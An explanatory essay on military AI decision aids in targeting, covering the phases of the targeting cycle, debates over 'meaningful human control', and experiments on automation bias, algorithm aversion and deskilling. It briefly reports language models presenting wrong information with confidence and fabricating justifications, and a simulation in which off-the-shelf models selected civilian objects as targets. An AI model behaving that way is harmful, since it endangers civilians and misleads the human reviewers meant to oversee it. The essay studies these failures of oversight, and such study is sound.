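# Do military AI rules protect human judgement from decision-support tools?

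## Military decision aids and the idea of human control

A military decision aid is software that analyses data and gives a person information, rankings or recommendations, but does not itself apply force. Armed forces have used such programs since the 1970s. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, the early ones relied on complex decision trees written by hand. Developers now train the software on large datasets to pick out tanks in drone footage, sift intercepted calls or draft briefings. Many decision aids, such as those that plan supply runs, are only remotely connected with violence. The contested ones help military staff decide whom or what to attack. A person still makes the final decision, and the dispute is about how much that decision matters when software has prepared everything leading up to it.

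### One target, from detection to damage report

Militaries describe how they choose and attack targets as a cycle, though doctrines differ in the details. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) reduce several doctrines to four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Force is used only in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have begun long before.

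Suppose a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a town, and a drone films a truck beside a warehouse. At the detection stage, an image-recognition model marks the truck in the footage as a possible rocket launcher, and an analyst decides whether to look more closely. To identify the truck, the software compares the image with radar tracks, intercepted calls and older pictures, and returns a match with a vehicle that drones filmed near earlier launches. The analyst must judge whether the match means anything. (When the possible target is a person, Blanchard and Bruun explain, the software can flag someone as a suspect because their daily movements correlate with those of existing suspects.) At the nomination stage, the software ranks the truck on a list of candidate targets, and a targeting officer decides whether it belongs there.

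People have the most to do in the legal and collateral-damage assessment. They must establish that the truck is a military target, estimate how many civilians are in or near the warehouse, decide whether the harm to them would be out of proportion to the military gain, and look for a weapon or time of attack that would reduce that harm. A decision aid can map nearby hospitals and water mains, refine the damage estimate and propose a munition, but the commander and the legal adviser still weigh lives against military advantage.

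The commander then reads a summary, which the software may also have compiled, and approves or rejects the strike. During the strike, the software tracks the truck, alerts the crew if it moves and shows which weapon is available. The crew fires, and can call off the attack if a family walks into view. Afterwards, the software compares images taken before and after the strike and drafts a damage report. An analyst decides whether the launcher has been destroyed or must go back on the target list.

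Blanchard and Bruun regard software that shapes the overall goals as mostly an aspiration, and place current and near-future use in the other three phases. Even so, by the time a commander approves the strike, software has helped to shape the decision at several points. If the truck was misidentified earlier, the mistake can be presented to the commander as fact.

### A map, a list and a drafting agent

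The tools differ in how much human thinking they replace. Maps that combine data from many sensors replace relatively little. *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, by Nadibaidze, gives the examples of Ukraine's Kropyva and GIS Arta, which use radar, drone footage and other sources to compute where Russian forces are and send the positions to artillery units in real time. They are nicknamed "artillery Uber". MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, similarly combines satellite data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that users can set their own triggers for alerts and question the system in plain English. Such a map need not recommend anything, but it still determines what an officer looks at, and it will not show a school bus that the sensors missed.

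Some decision-support software produces a ranked target list. It scores people or objects by how closely they resemble known targets and puts the closest matches at the top, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. The officer can reject any entry, but an officer who works from the top down has accepted the software's order before opening the first file, and doesn't get to review whatever the scoring left out.

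A language-model agent gives the person an argument as well as a target. A language model is software trained on text to produce text, and an agent is a version that can carry out a chain of tasks. Given the truck, an agent could collect the intelligence on it, propose two or three combinations of weapon and timing, and write a rationale for each. Public evidence of such tools is thin and comes largely from the people offering them. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose the munition for a target. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,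 warns that language models can present wrong information with confidence and fabricate justifications. That fault is worse here than in a map, because a busy reviewer would check the recommendation by reading its written justification.

### Where the autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. People set general limits in advance, for example on the type of vehicle the weapon may attack, the area and the number of hours, and the weapon then selects the specific target. With a decision aid, a person makes the specific decision and the software only informs it.

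This difference changes how harm occurs. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. According to Blanchard and Bruun, engineers and commanders make an autonomous weapon safer by limiting its targets, range and running time, or by fitting an off switch, but for a decision aid they should work on the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard its output.

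In the field, the boundary can depend on a setting. The same American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* therefore says that the line "turns on target judgment". Under this definition, an operator who fires at the top target on a ranked list has selected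 it, just as an operator who spent an hour on the file has.

### Why armed forces want decision aids

The military's strongest reason for using these tools is the volume of information. Satellites, drones and intercepts now produce more material than analysts can look at, and unexamined material cannot help protect anyone. Software that discards empty footage frees people for the questions that need human judgement. According to CSET, demand is greatest at the operational level of war, where commanders have to combine a great deal of information quickly and lives depend on the outcome. Officials who promote the tools insist that they only support decisions. Nadibaidze records that Frank Whitworth, as director of the US agency that runs the Maven Smart System, called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

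The second reason is speed. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine explicitly presents AI as a way to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the interval between spotting a target and hitting it. The Joint Staff approved the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg's reporters read it. If a launcher drives off after ten minutes, a staff that needs twenty cannot hit it. An army that decides slowly may also lose to one that decides fast, and its soldiers and the civilians it defends would suffer.

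Faster software may not give people more time to think. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, examine nuclear early warning, where less than thirty minutes typically pass between launch and impact. Faster detection should give leaders more of that time to decide. But even a system with an excellent test record can raise a rare false alarm, and nobody can tell from test statistics whether a particular alarm is false. Somebody has to check, and because the system's inner workings are hard to inspect, checking may use up the minutes the software saved. The stakes are lower in ordinary targeting, but a proper check still reduces the time saved, and the easiest way to keep that time is to skip the check.

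The promise of fewer errors matters most to civilians. A program can compare reports from several sensors, expose a contradiction that a tired analyst would miss, and apply the same criteria at any hour. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hope for automatic checks of proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything odd. These ideas are sensible, and the fair comparison is with unaided staff reviewing the same images, who also make mistakes. So far, though, the benefit is expected rather than shown. The Joint Staff writes in its doctrine only that AI "may" corroborate information, and the targeting experts were describing a hope. CSET cautions that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, that data on actual combat is scarce, and that no amount of data removes the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next. The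 Joint Staff also warns in the doctrine against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

The vocabulary for that oversight comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense (2012) required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase in its revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and thought that changing it would have been very significant.

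Critics of autonomous weapons adopted a different phrase, "human control", often with "meaningful" in front. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces this concern to the international debate of the mid-2010s. An early statement is a briefing paper with "meaningful human control" in its title, which Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for a UN meeting of experts in April 2016 and the London campaign group Article 36 published. The phrase has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means that a person must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be really theirs. The phrase is still used, and the International Committee of the Red Cross put it in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its appeal to governments on 18 November 2026.

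Each wording suits the policy of those who use it. "Meaningful" implies a minimum level of control, and that weapons below it should be banned. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). "Appropriate levels" implies no fixed minimum. The level can vary by weapon, and the "judgment" can be a commander's decision to release the weapon, with nobody steering it afterwards. The Joint Staff wrote in the 2026 doctrine that the military may one day need "completely autonomous systems", which gives it good reason to prefer a phrase that does not rule them out.

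In their 2025 drafts, UN negotiators combined the two camps' terms, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with the required level varying by circumstance. The wording reads as a compromise, but states still disagreed over whether the rules should be binding. At the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which the talks take place, at least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel signalled their opposition beforehand, and Washington proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The conference settled on two more years of talks.

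Bode thinks that military practice has been determining what counts as human control while diplomats argue about wording. Navies began to automate air defence in the 1960s because people could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles. The remaining operators became supervisors, who had little to do for long stretches and then a few seconds to decide. Bode finds problems of this kind among the factors behind the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Militaries still went on treating the arrangement as human control. If she is right, habit can lower the standard even when the written rules stay the same.

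### Understanding, time and the power to refuse

It helps to consider the components of human control over decision aids separately, because each can fail on its own. The first is understanding. The commander in the earlier example needs to know what information the software had when it marked the truck, what information it lacked, and in what conditions it tends to make errors. A general accuracy figure is not enough because, as Amoroso and colleagues argue in the nuclear case, it describes the average target rather than this one.

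Reviewers also need enough time. The enemy may limit that time, as with an incoming missile, or the reviewers' own side may do so. Amoroso and colleagues use the term "induced" scarcity for the second situation, in which superiors expect people to approve targets as fast as software can produce them. The distinction matters for anyone writing rules because an army can control the pace only in the second situation.

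The last component of human control is the power to refuse. Formally, every decision aid leaves this power intact, because the user may accept, revise or reject the output. Within an organisation, it can be weaker. An officer who wrongly overrides the software will have to answer for it personally, whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine. This incentive to accept the recommendation remains even when the officer has a clear explanation and plenty of time. Conversely, a commander who has full authority to refuse but does not know why a target is on the list has no basis for refusing.

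Rules on autonomous weapons mostly take these three things for granted once a person makes the decision. Nadibaidze observes that decision aids are not a formal topic in the UN talks because, in theory, humans already make the targeting decisions. The human decision is the safeguard, and a decision aid by definition leaves that decision to a person. Yet people tend to follow automated advice even against contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias, and they may lose the skill to check the advice if they stop practising it. A tool that weakens human judgement in these ways still leaves the signature, the chain of command and the formal right to refuse in place. An approval given without any judgement would therefore satisfy a rule that requires only that a person decide.

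## How a decision aid sways the person who approves its advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a decision aid marks a bread van as a rocket launcher and an analyst approves the identification despite contrary evidence in the footage. An error of omission is missing something because the software raised no alert, as when the software overlooks a family sheltering behind a real launcher and the analyst misses them too, although they are visible in the footage. A rule that a person must approve every recommendation deals mainly with errors of commission, because there is nothing to approve or reject when the software raises no alert.

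### The cockpit experiments

The classic experiments on both errors come from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 80 students who flew a simple simulator, half of them with computer advice. All the students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Those with advice also had a program that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the program could be wrong and told them the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the program missed six and gave wrong instructions at another six.

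*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the work, records that students with the program missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, whereas students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the program also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent, but most of them still followed it when the gauges contradicted it.

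Even so, the program helped on average. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An army that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the tool had improved its decisions and overlook the automation bias that had made its staff much worse at handling the tool's failures.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Since they knew the right procedure and did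 not follow it, a soldier's assurance that he would never simply trust the software is weak evidence of what he would do.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

A simulator like this has no ranked list of targets, and such a list can influence reviewers before they check anything. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first value they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the truck from the earlier example appears third on a list of likely launchers, the targeting officer starts by assuming it probably is one and looks for a reason to remove it, whereas without the list the officer would have needed a reason to add it. Three blurry images may be too little to justify either step, so the truck would stay on the list.

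Confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes, makes the anchor harder to shift. Someone who expects a launcher sees a launch rail in a long shape under a tarpaulin that others would take for a ladder. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. An analyst could likewise be sincere in reporting supporting evidence that nobody saw.

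The reviewer also depends on the software to select what to consider, an effect known as framing. Suppose the file on the truck contains three images of it near launch sites but omits the forty mornings when it delivered flour. Every image is genuine, but even a careful reviewer could approve the strike because the deliveries don't appear on the screen. The students in the simulator had an advantage over this reviewer because their gauges were always accurate.

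A confidence score can hide what the software doesn't know. If a tool labels a truck as a launcher with 87 per cent confidence, the figure looks like the chance that the label is right, but it may only measure how closely the truck resembles launchers in the training data. It cannot account for facts missing from the software's records, such as the truck's use for flour deliveries. Writing "87 per cent" instead of "probably" also makes the estimate look more exact without adding any evidence.

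Time pressure makes this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey report that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they already have a lot to attend to. Decision aids can add to the load by producing more targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each of the fifty, including the time to work out who lives next door. Nadibaidze mentions accounts from Gaza of approvals within seconds. Shereshevsky's own worry is that armies would attack far more lawful targets than before, which even a perfect check of each target would not prevent.

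People who share responsibility can also each leave it to the others. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds when they felt that the program had taken over responsibility for the task. People usually put in less effort when they share a job, and Aviation Today reports that they treat a computer as one of the team. This can happen at more points in a targeting staff, where several people share the job. The analyst may assume that the legal adviser would stop a bad strike, while the legal adviser assumes that the analyst has verified the truck. The commander may then wrongly assume from their signatures that both checked the strike.

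### When the advice comes with an argument

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. Most of the evidence on how professionals respond comes from medicine. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors judged both the reasoning and the final answers of language models. In the 265 cases in which they preferred one model's visible reasoning, they ranked its answer first 58 per cent of the time. In the 50 cases in which they rejected the reasoning, they ranked its answer first only once. Relying on the reasoning is sensible as long as good reasoning and right answers go together, but the doctors also trusted some incorrect answers and distrusted some correct ones. A military reviewer who can read the rationale for a strike but cannot inspect the site is in a weaker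 position to check the advice than a doctor who can examine the patient.

A person reviewing a model's advice would have errors to catch. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which off-the-shelf language models chose the military actions. All three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent, and they tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. These are older models without military tuning, and no person reviewed their choices. The simulations therefore show what sort of recommendation a reviewer might face, but not how many of the errors a reviewer would miss.

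### Testing civilians and cadets on a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within a few seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The survey compared different people and did not train anyone, but if the same pattern occurs as one person learns, a short introductory course could lead a recruit who was sceptical of AI to rely on it too much.

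Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that military education partly explains the difference, but admit that they cannot prove it, because cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their training. Knowing more about AI also did not by itself predict fewer errors in the analysis.

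The 8 per cent probably understates the problem. Kahn and colleagues counted an error only when someone switched to the wrong answer. If a cadet had already misidentified the aircraft and the advice then repeated the mistake, it apparently did not count. Every cadet also answered before seeing the advice, which protects against anchoring in a way that a ranked list does not. And the design could not test errors of omission, a large gap given how many the students made in the simulator.

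Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-judged trust. It might be outside the experiment, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. A reviewer who sees a confidence score of "87 per cent" on a target file may also have no way of knowing whether the score is connected with accuracy.

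### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject software's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the software is more reliable. This can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the US Navy plans for this error by telling F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

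The best evidence of aversion to algorithms among soldiers is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and the gap was wider when many civilians were likely to die. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He also complains, reasonably, that legal scholars keep asserting that the bias affects targeting without testing the claim.

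However, soldiers who prefer a human source may still miss the software's mistakes. Suppose they approved 70 of 100 strikes when officers proposed them and 60 of the same 100 when software did. They would be averse to the software, but the ten strikes they dropped might all have been sound, while the wrong ones went ahead. Shereshevsky himself calls his work a single study with clear limits, but it does undermine the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes.

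Senior officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems whose features he varied. The officers trusted a system more if it served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence that soldiers do not defer uncritically to machines. But the survey measured what officers think they would trust. The pilots who shut down their engines also gave sensible answers on a questionnaire, so such answers may not predict how people behave.

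Kahn and colleagues report aversion among West Point cadets in 44 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, far above the figure for automation bias. But they counted every failure to switch after correct advice as aversion, which seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

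Because people make both errors, adding a person to a good tool does not always improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors and AI together did not reliably do better than AI alone.

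### Warnings, explanations and accountability

The simplest remedies have done badly in experiments. In a second study, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator, some alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the program's instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the order to verify nor the reminder on the screen made a measurable difference. Teaching students about the bias did help, but they still followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions (43 per cent), compared with 3.8 under ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on errors of omission, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published version.

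The difference makes sense because an instruction gives a trained person a chance to question it, while silence from the software gives them nothing to question. To catch what the software misses, they have to search the whole scene as if they didn't have the tool.

Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between human and machine sources, and the researchers conclude that it made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. An explanation that makes people less reluctant to approve is an improvement when the recommendation is sound, but it could do harm when the recommendation is wrong, as some medical studies found. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study,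 explanations made doctors agree more with the suggested diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps if it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the date and source of each image, but a paragraph on why the truck is a launcher mostly encourages the reviewer to agree.

A sense of accountability is hard to impose from outside. Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their decisions and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether it was imposed, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The study gives little support to a rule that relies on naming a responsible officer to improve checking.

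### What a human check is worth

Human review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer catches the tool's errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 20 through, and one who catches 30 per cent lets 70 through. A reviewer who approves everything lets all 100 through, but his signature looks the same as the others'.

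Suppose the developers halve the tool's errors to 50. If the reviewers come to trust it more and catch only 30 per cent, 35 errors get through, compared with 20 when the tool was worse but the reviewers were more alert. These numbers are invented, but the effect does occur. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), on AI advice to doctors, similarly warns that high accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to detect. Over years of use, reviewers may also lose the skill to check the tool's advice.

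The catch rate, or the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, can mislead if nobody also counts the correct ones they reject. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejected 80 per cent of them all at random would catch about 80 of the errors but also discard about 720 of the 900 correct recommendations. If some of those were warnings that a building was full of civilians, discarding them could lead to civilian deaths as well as missed military opportunities.

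The check is even weaker if the reviewer and the tool rely on the same data. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from something missing in that data, like the flour deliveries. The reviewer can find only the other 40, and catching 80 per cent of them removes 32 errors and leaves 68. A second, equally good reviewer with the same data would find about six more. If instead the first reviewer could telephone somebody who knows the street, all 100 errors could potentially be found, and catching 80 per cent would leave 20. In this example, adding an independent source removes far more errors than adding a second reviewer.

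### From the laboratory to a targeting staff

Trained staffs may do better than the people in these experiments. Students in a simulator have little at stake and a few minutes of practice, while armies select their people, train them for months and can discipline them. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage automation bias because they control training, testing and procedures more tightly than companies do. But she thinks merely putting a person in front of the machine creates "a false sense of security". The cadets' results partly fit her optimism.

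Other differences suggest the opposite, that military users would be swayed more than the participants were. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about as often as it was right. A tool that an army has accepted for use would presumably be right most of the time, so its users would have less reason to stay alert. In both the simulator and the easier aircraft rounds, participants could find the correct answer by looking at the screen, but an analyst working from drone footage often has no such answer to check. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than they would be after reviewing dozens of targets on a night shift.

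A targeting staff has several reviewers, but that does not guarantee that one of them will notice a mistake. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, on either kind of error. This finding may not fully apply to a real staff, because the second student in each pair was busy with multiplication problems and had the same display as the first. A real staff includes an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist, who have different expertise and sometimes different sources. If one of them can consult evidence that the software did not use, the staff should catch more mistakes than a single reviewer would. If they all read the same summary from the same tool, they may do no better than one reviewer, as with Skitka's pairs.

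Mistakes also pass from one member of a staff to the next, so the lawyer and the weapons specialist may each do careful work on a truck that the analyst misidentified. Superiors can make this worse by requiring staff to rely on the software more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues point out that the resulting errors would be the fault of the organisation, not of any individual's bias, and propose studying them through experiments with whole teams. None of the experiments above tested a full targeting staff, with its usual sources and workload, using a tool that was occasionally wrong. An army that has not run such a test on its own staff, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many they find, does not know whether its reviewers are more like the one who leaves 20 errors or the one who leaves 70.

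## How people lose the skill to check the tool

A test with planted errors measures how well a staff catches the tool's mistakes at the time of the test. The same people may do worse after five years with the tool, even if none of them has become lazier or more trusting. The decline starts with cognitive offloading, or handing a tool the reasoning that a person would otherwise do. People who offload their reasoning get less practice at it, and this leads to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task without the tool. A less skilled reviewer notices fewer of the tool's mistakes.

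Suppose an analyst has spent years searching drone footage for rocket launchers. She has seen hundreds of trucks carrying ladders, pipes and market stalls under tarpaulins, so she can tell when a supposed launch rail looks wrong. New software now marks the likely launchers, and she watches only the marked clips. At first she still spots the software's mistakes. But she sees fewer ordinary trucks, so her sense of what is ordinary fades and more of the software's marks look right to her. Because she finds fewer mistakes, the software seems more reliable, and she hands over more of the search.

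An analyst with automation bias could still find the tool's mistake if somebody made her look, so more time or a stricter superior might help her. Neither would do much for a deskilled analyst, who doesn't see the mistake even when she looks.

Offloading work to software is often sensible. Kahn credits AI with reducing soldiers' mental load but warns of "inappropriate offloading of judgment". An officer who lets software convert map coordinates loses little of the skill needed to review a strike. The danger comes when staff hand over the skill they need to check the tool.

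### Analysts, recruits and the weighing of a killing

The analyst in this example had the skill to begin with, but a recruit who trains with the software from the first day may never acquire it. A refresher course could bring back much of what the analyst knew, but it would not be enough for the recruit. An army that compared the recruit's results with last year's would also find no decline. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* discusses bringing decision aids into the basic education of officers, and lists overconfidence in technology and the erosion of fieldcraft among the risks. As the older analysts retire, an army could also run out of instructors who can do the work by hand.

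Moral deskilling happens when a person's habit of weighing a decision to kill weakens. Suppose the software estimates that a strike on a truck would kill two people in a warehouse, and shows that this is below the number that requires a more senior officer's approval. A commander who once would have asked who the two people were, and whether the strike could wait until they left, may come to check only that the number is low enough. In *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Klaus argues that virtues such as courage and mercy need constant practice, as planning skills do.

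Klaus offers an argument but no measurements, and moral deskilling would be hard to measure. Testers can plant a school bus in the footage and count who misses it, but they have no correct answer for how seriously a commander should have taken two deaths. Software could also have the opposite effect by showing a commander homes near a target that were missing from a paper file. A commander who approves dozens of strikes a day may also grow callous without any software.

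### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

The most direct evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used the software, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

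In the three months before they began using the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations, or six fewer patients in every hundred (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance on the tool.

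A comparison of two periods cannot show that the software caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. The doctors may have been busier in the second period, from which the researchers analysed 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 from the first. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That might mean good doctors have more skill to lose, but a centre whose first rate was high partly by luck would also tend to drop.

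It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the software, then to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results in the first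 and last phases were not significantly different.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after the tool had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital planning to remove its software, but a targeting staff has to check the tool while still using it, so its situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

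The Norwegian result may also be weak evidence about people who rely heavily on a tool. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much and kept searching for themselves. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The reported statistical range includes a fall of about five percentage points in the experienced doctors' detection rate. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the extra months of practice that all the less experienced doctors had by then could have hidden a loss.

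Doctors may even improve over a longer period. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. Over three years, its doctors kept up their detection rates without the software, and the best of them improved. Pedersen and colleagues reply that three years is long enough for doctors to get better for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill and concludes that such work does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Experts can probably lose some unaided skill within months, but nobody can yet say how often this happens or how long the loss lasts.

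### Programmers, chatbot users and pilots

A randomised experiment with programmers gives better evidence on skills that people never acquire. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library new to them, and gave only some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that a programmer needs to check an assistant's work. Participants who used the assistant mainly for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells such an assistant, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. But the quiz came right after a short task, so the experiment cannot show whether those who learned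 less would have caught up within a month.

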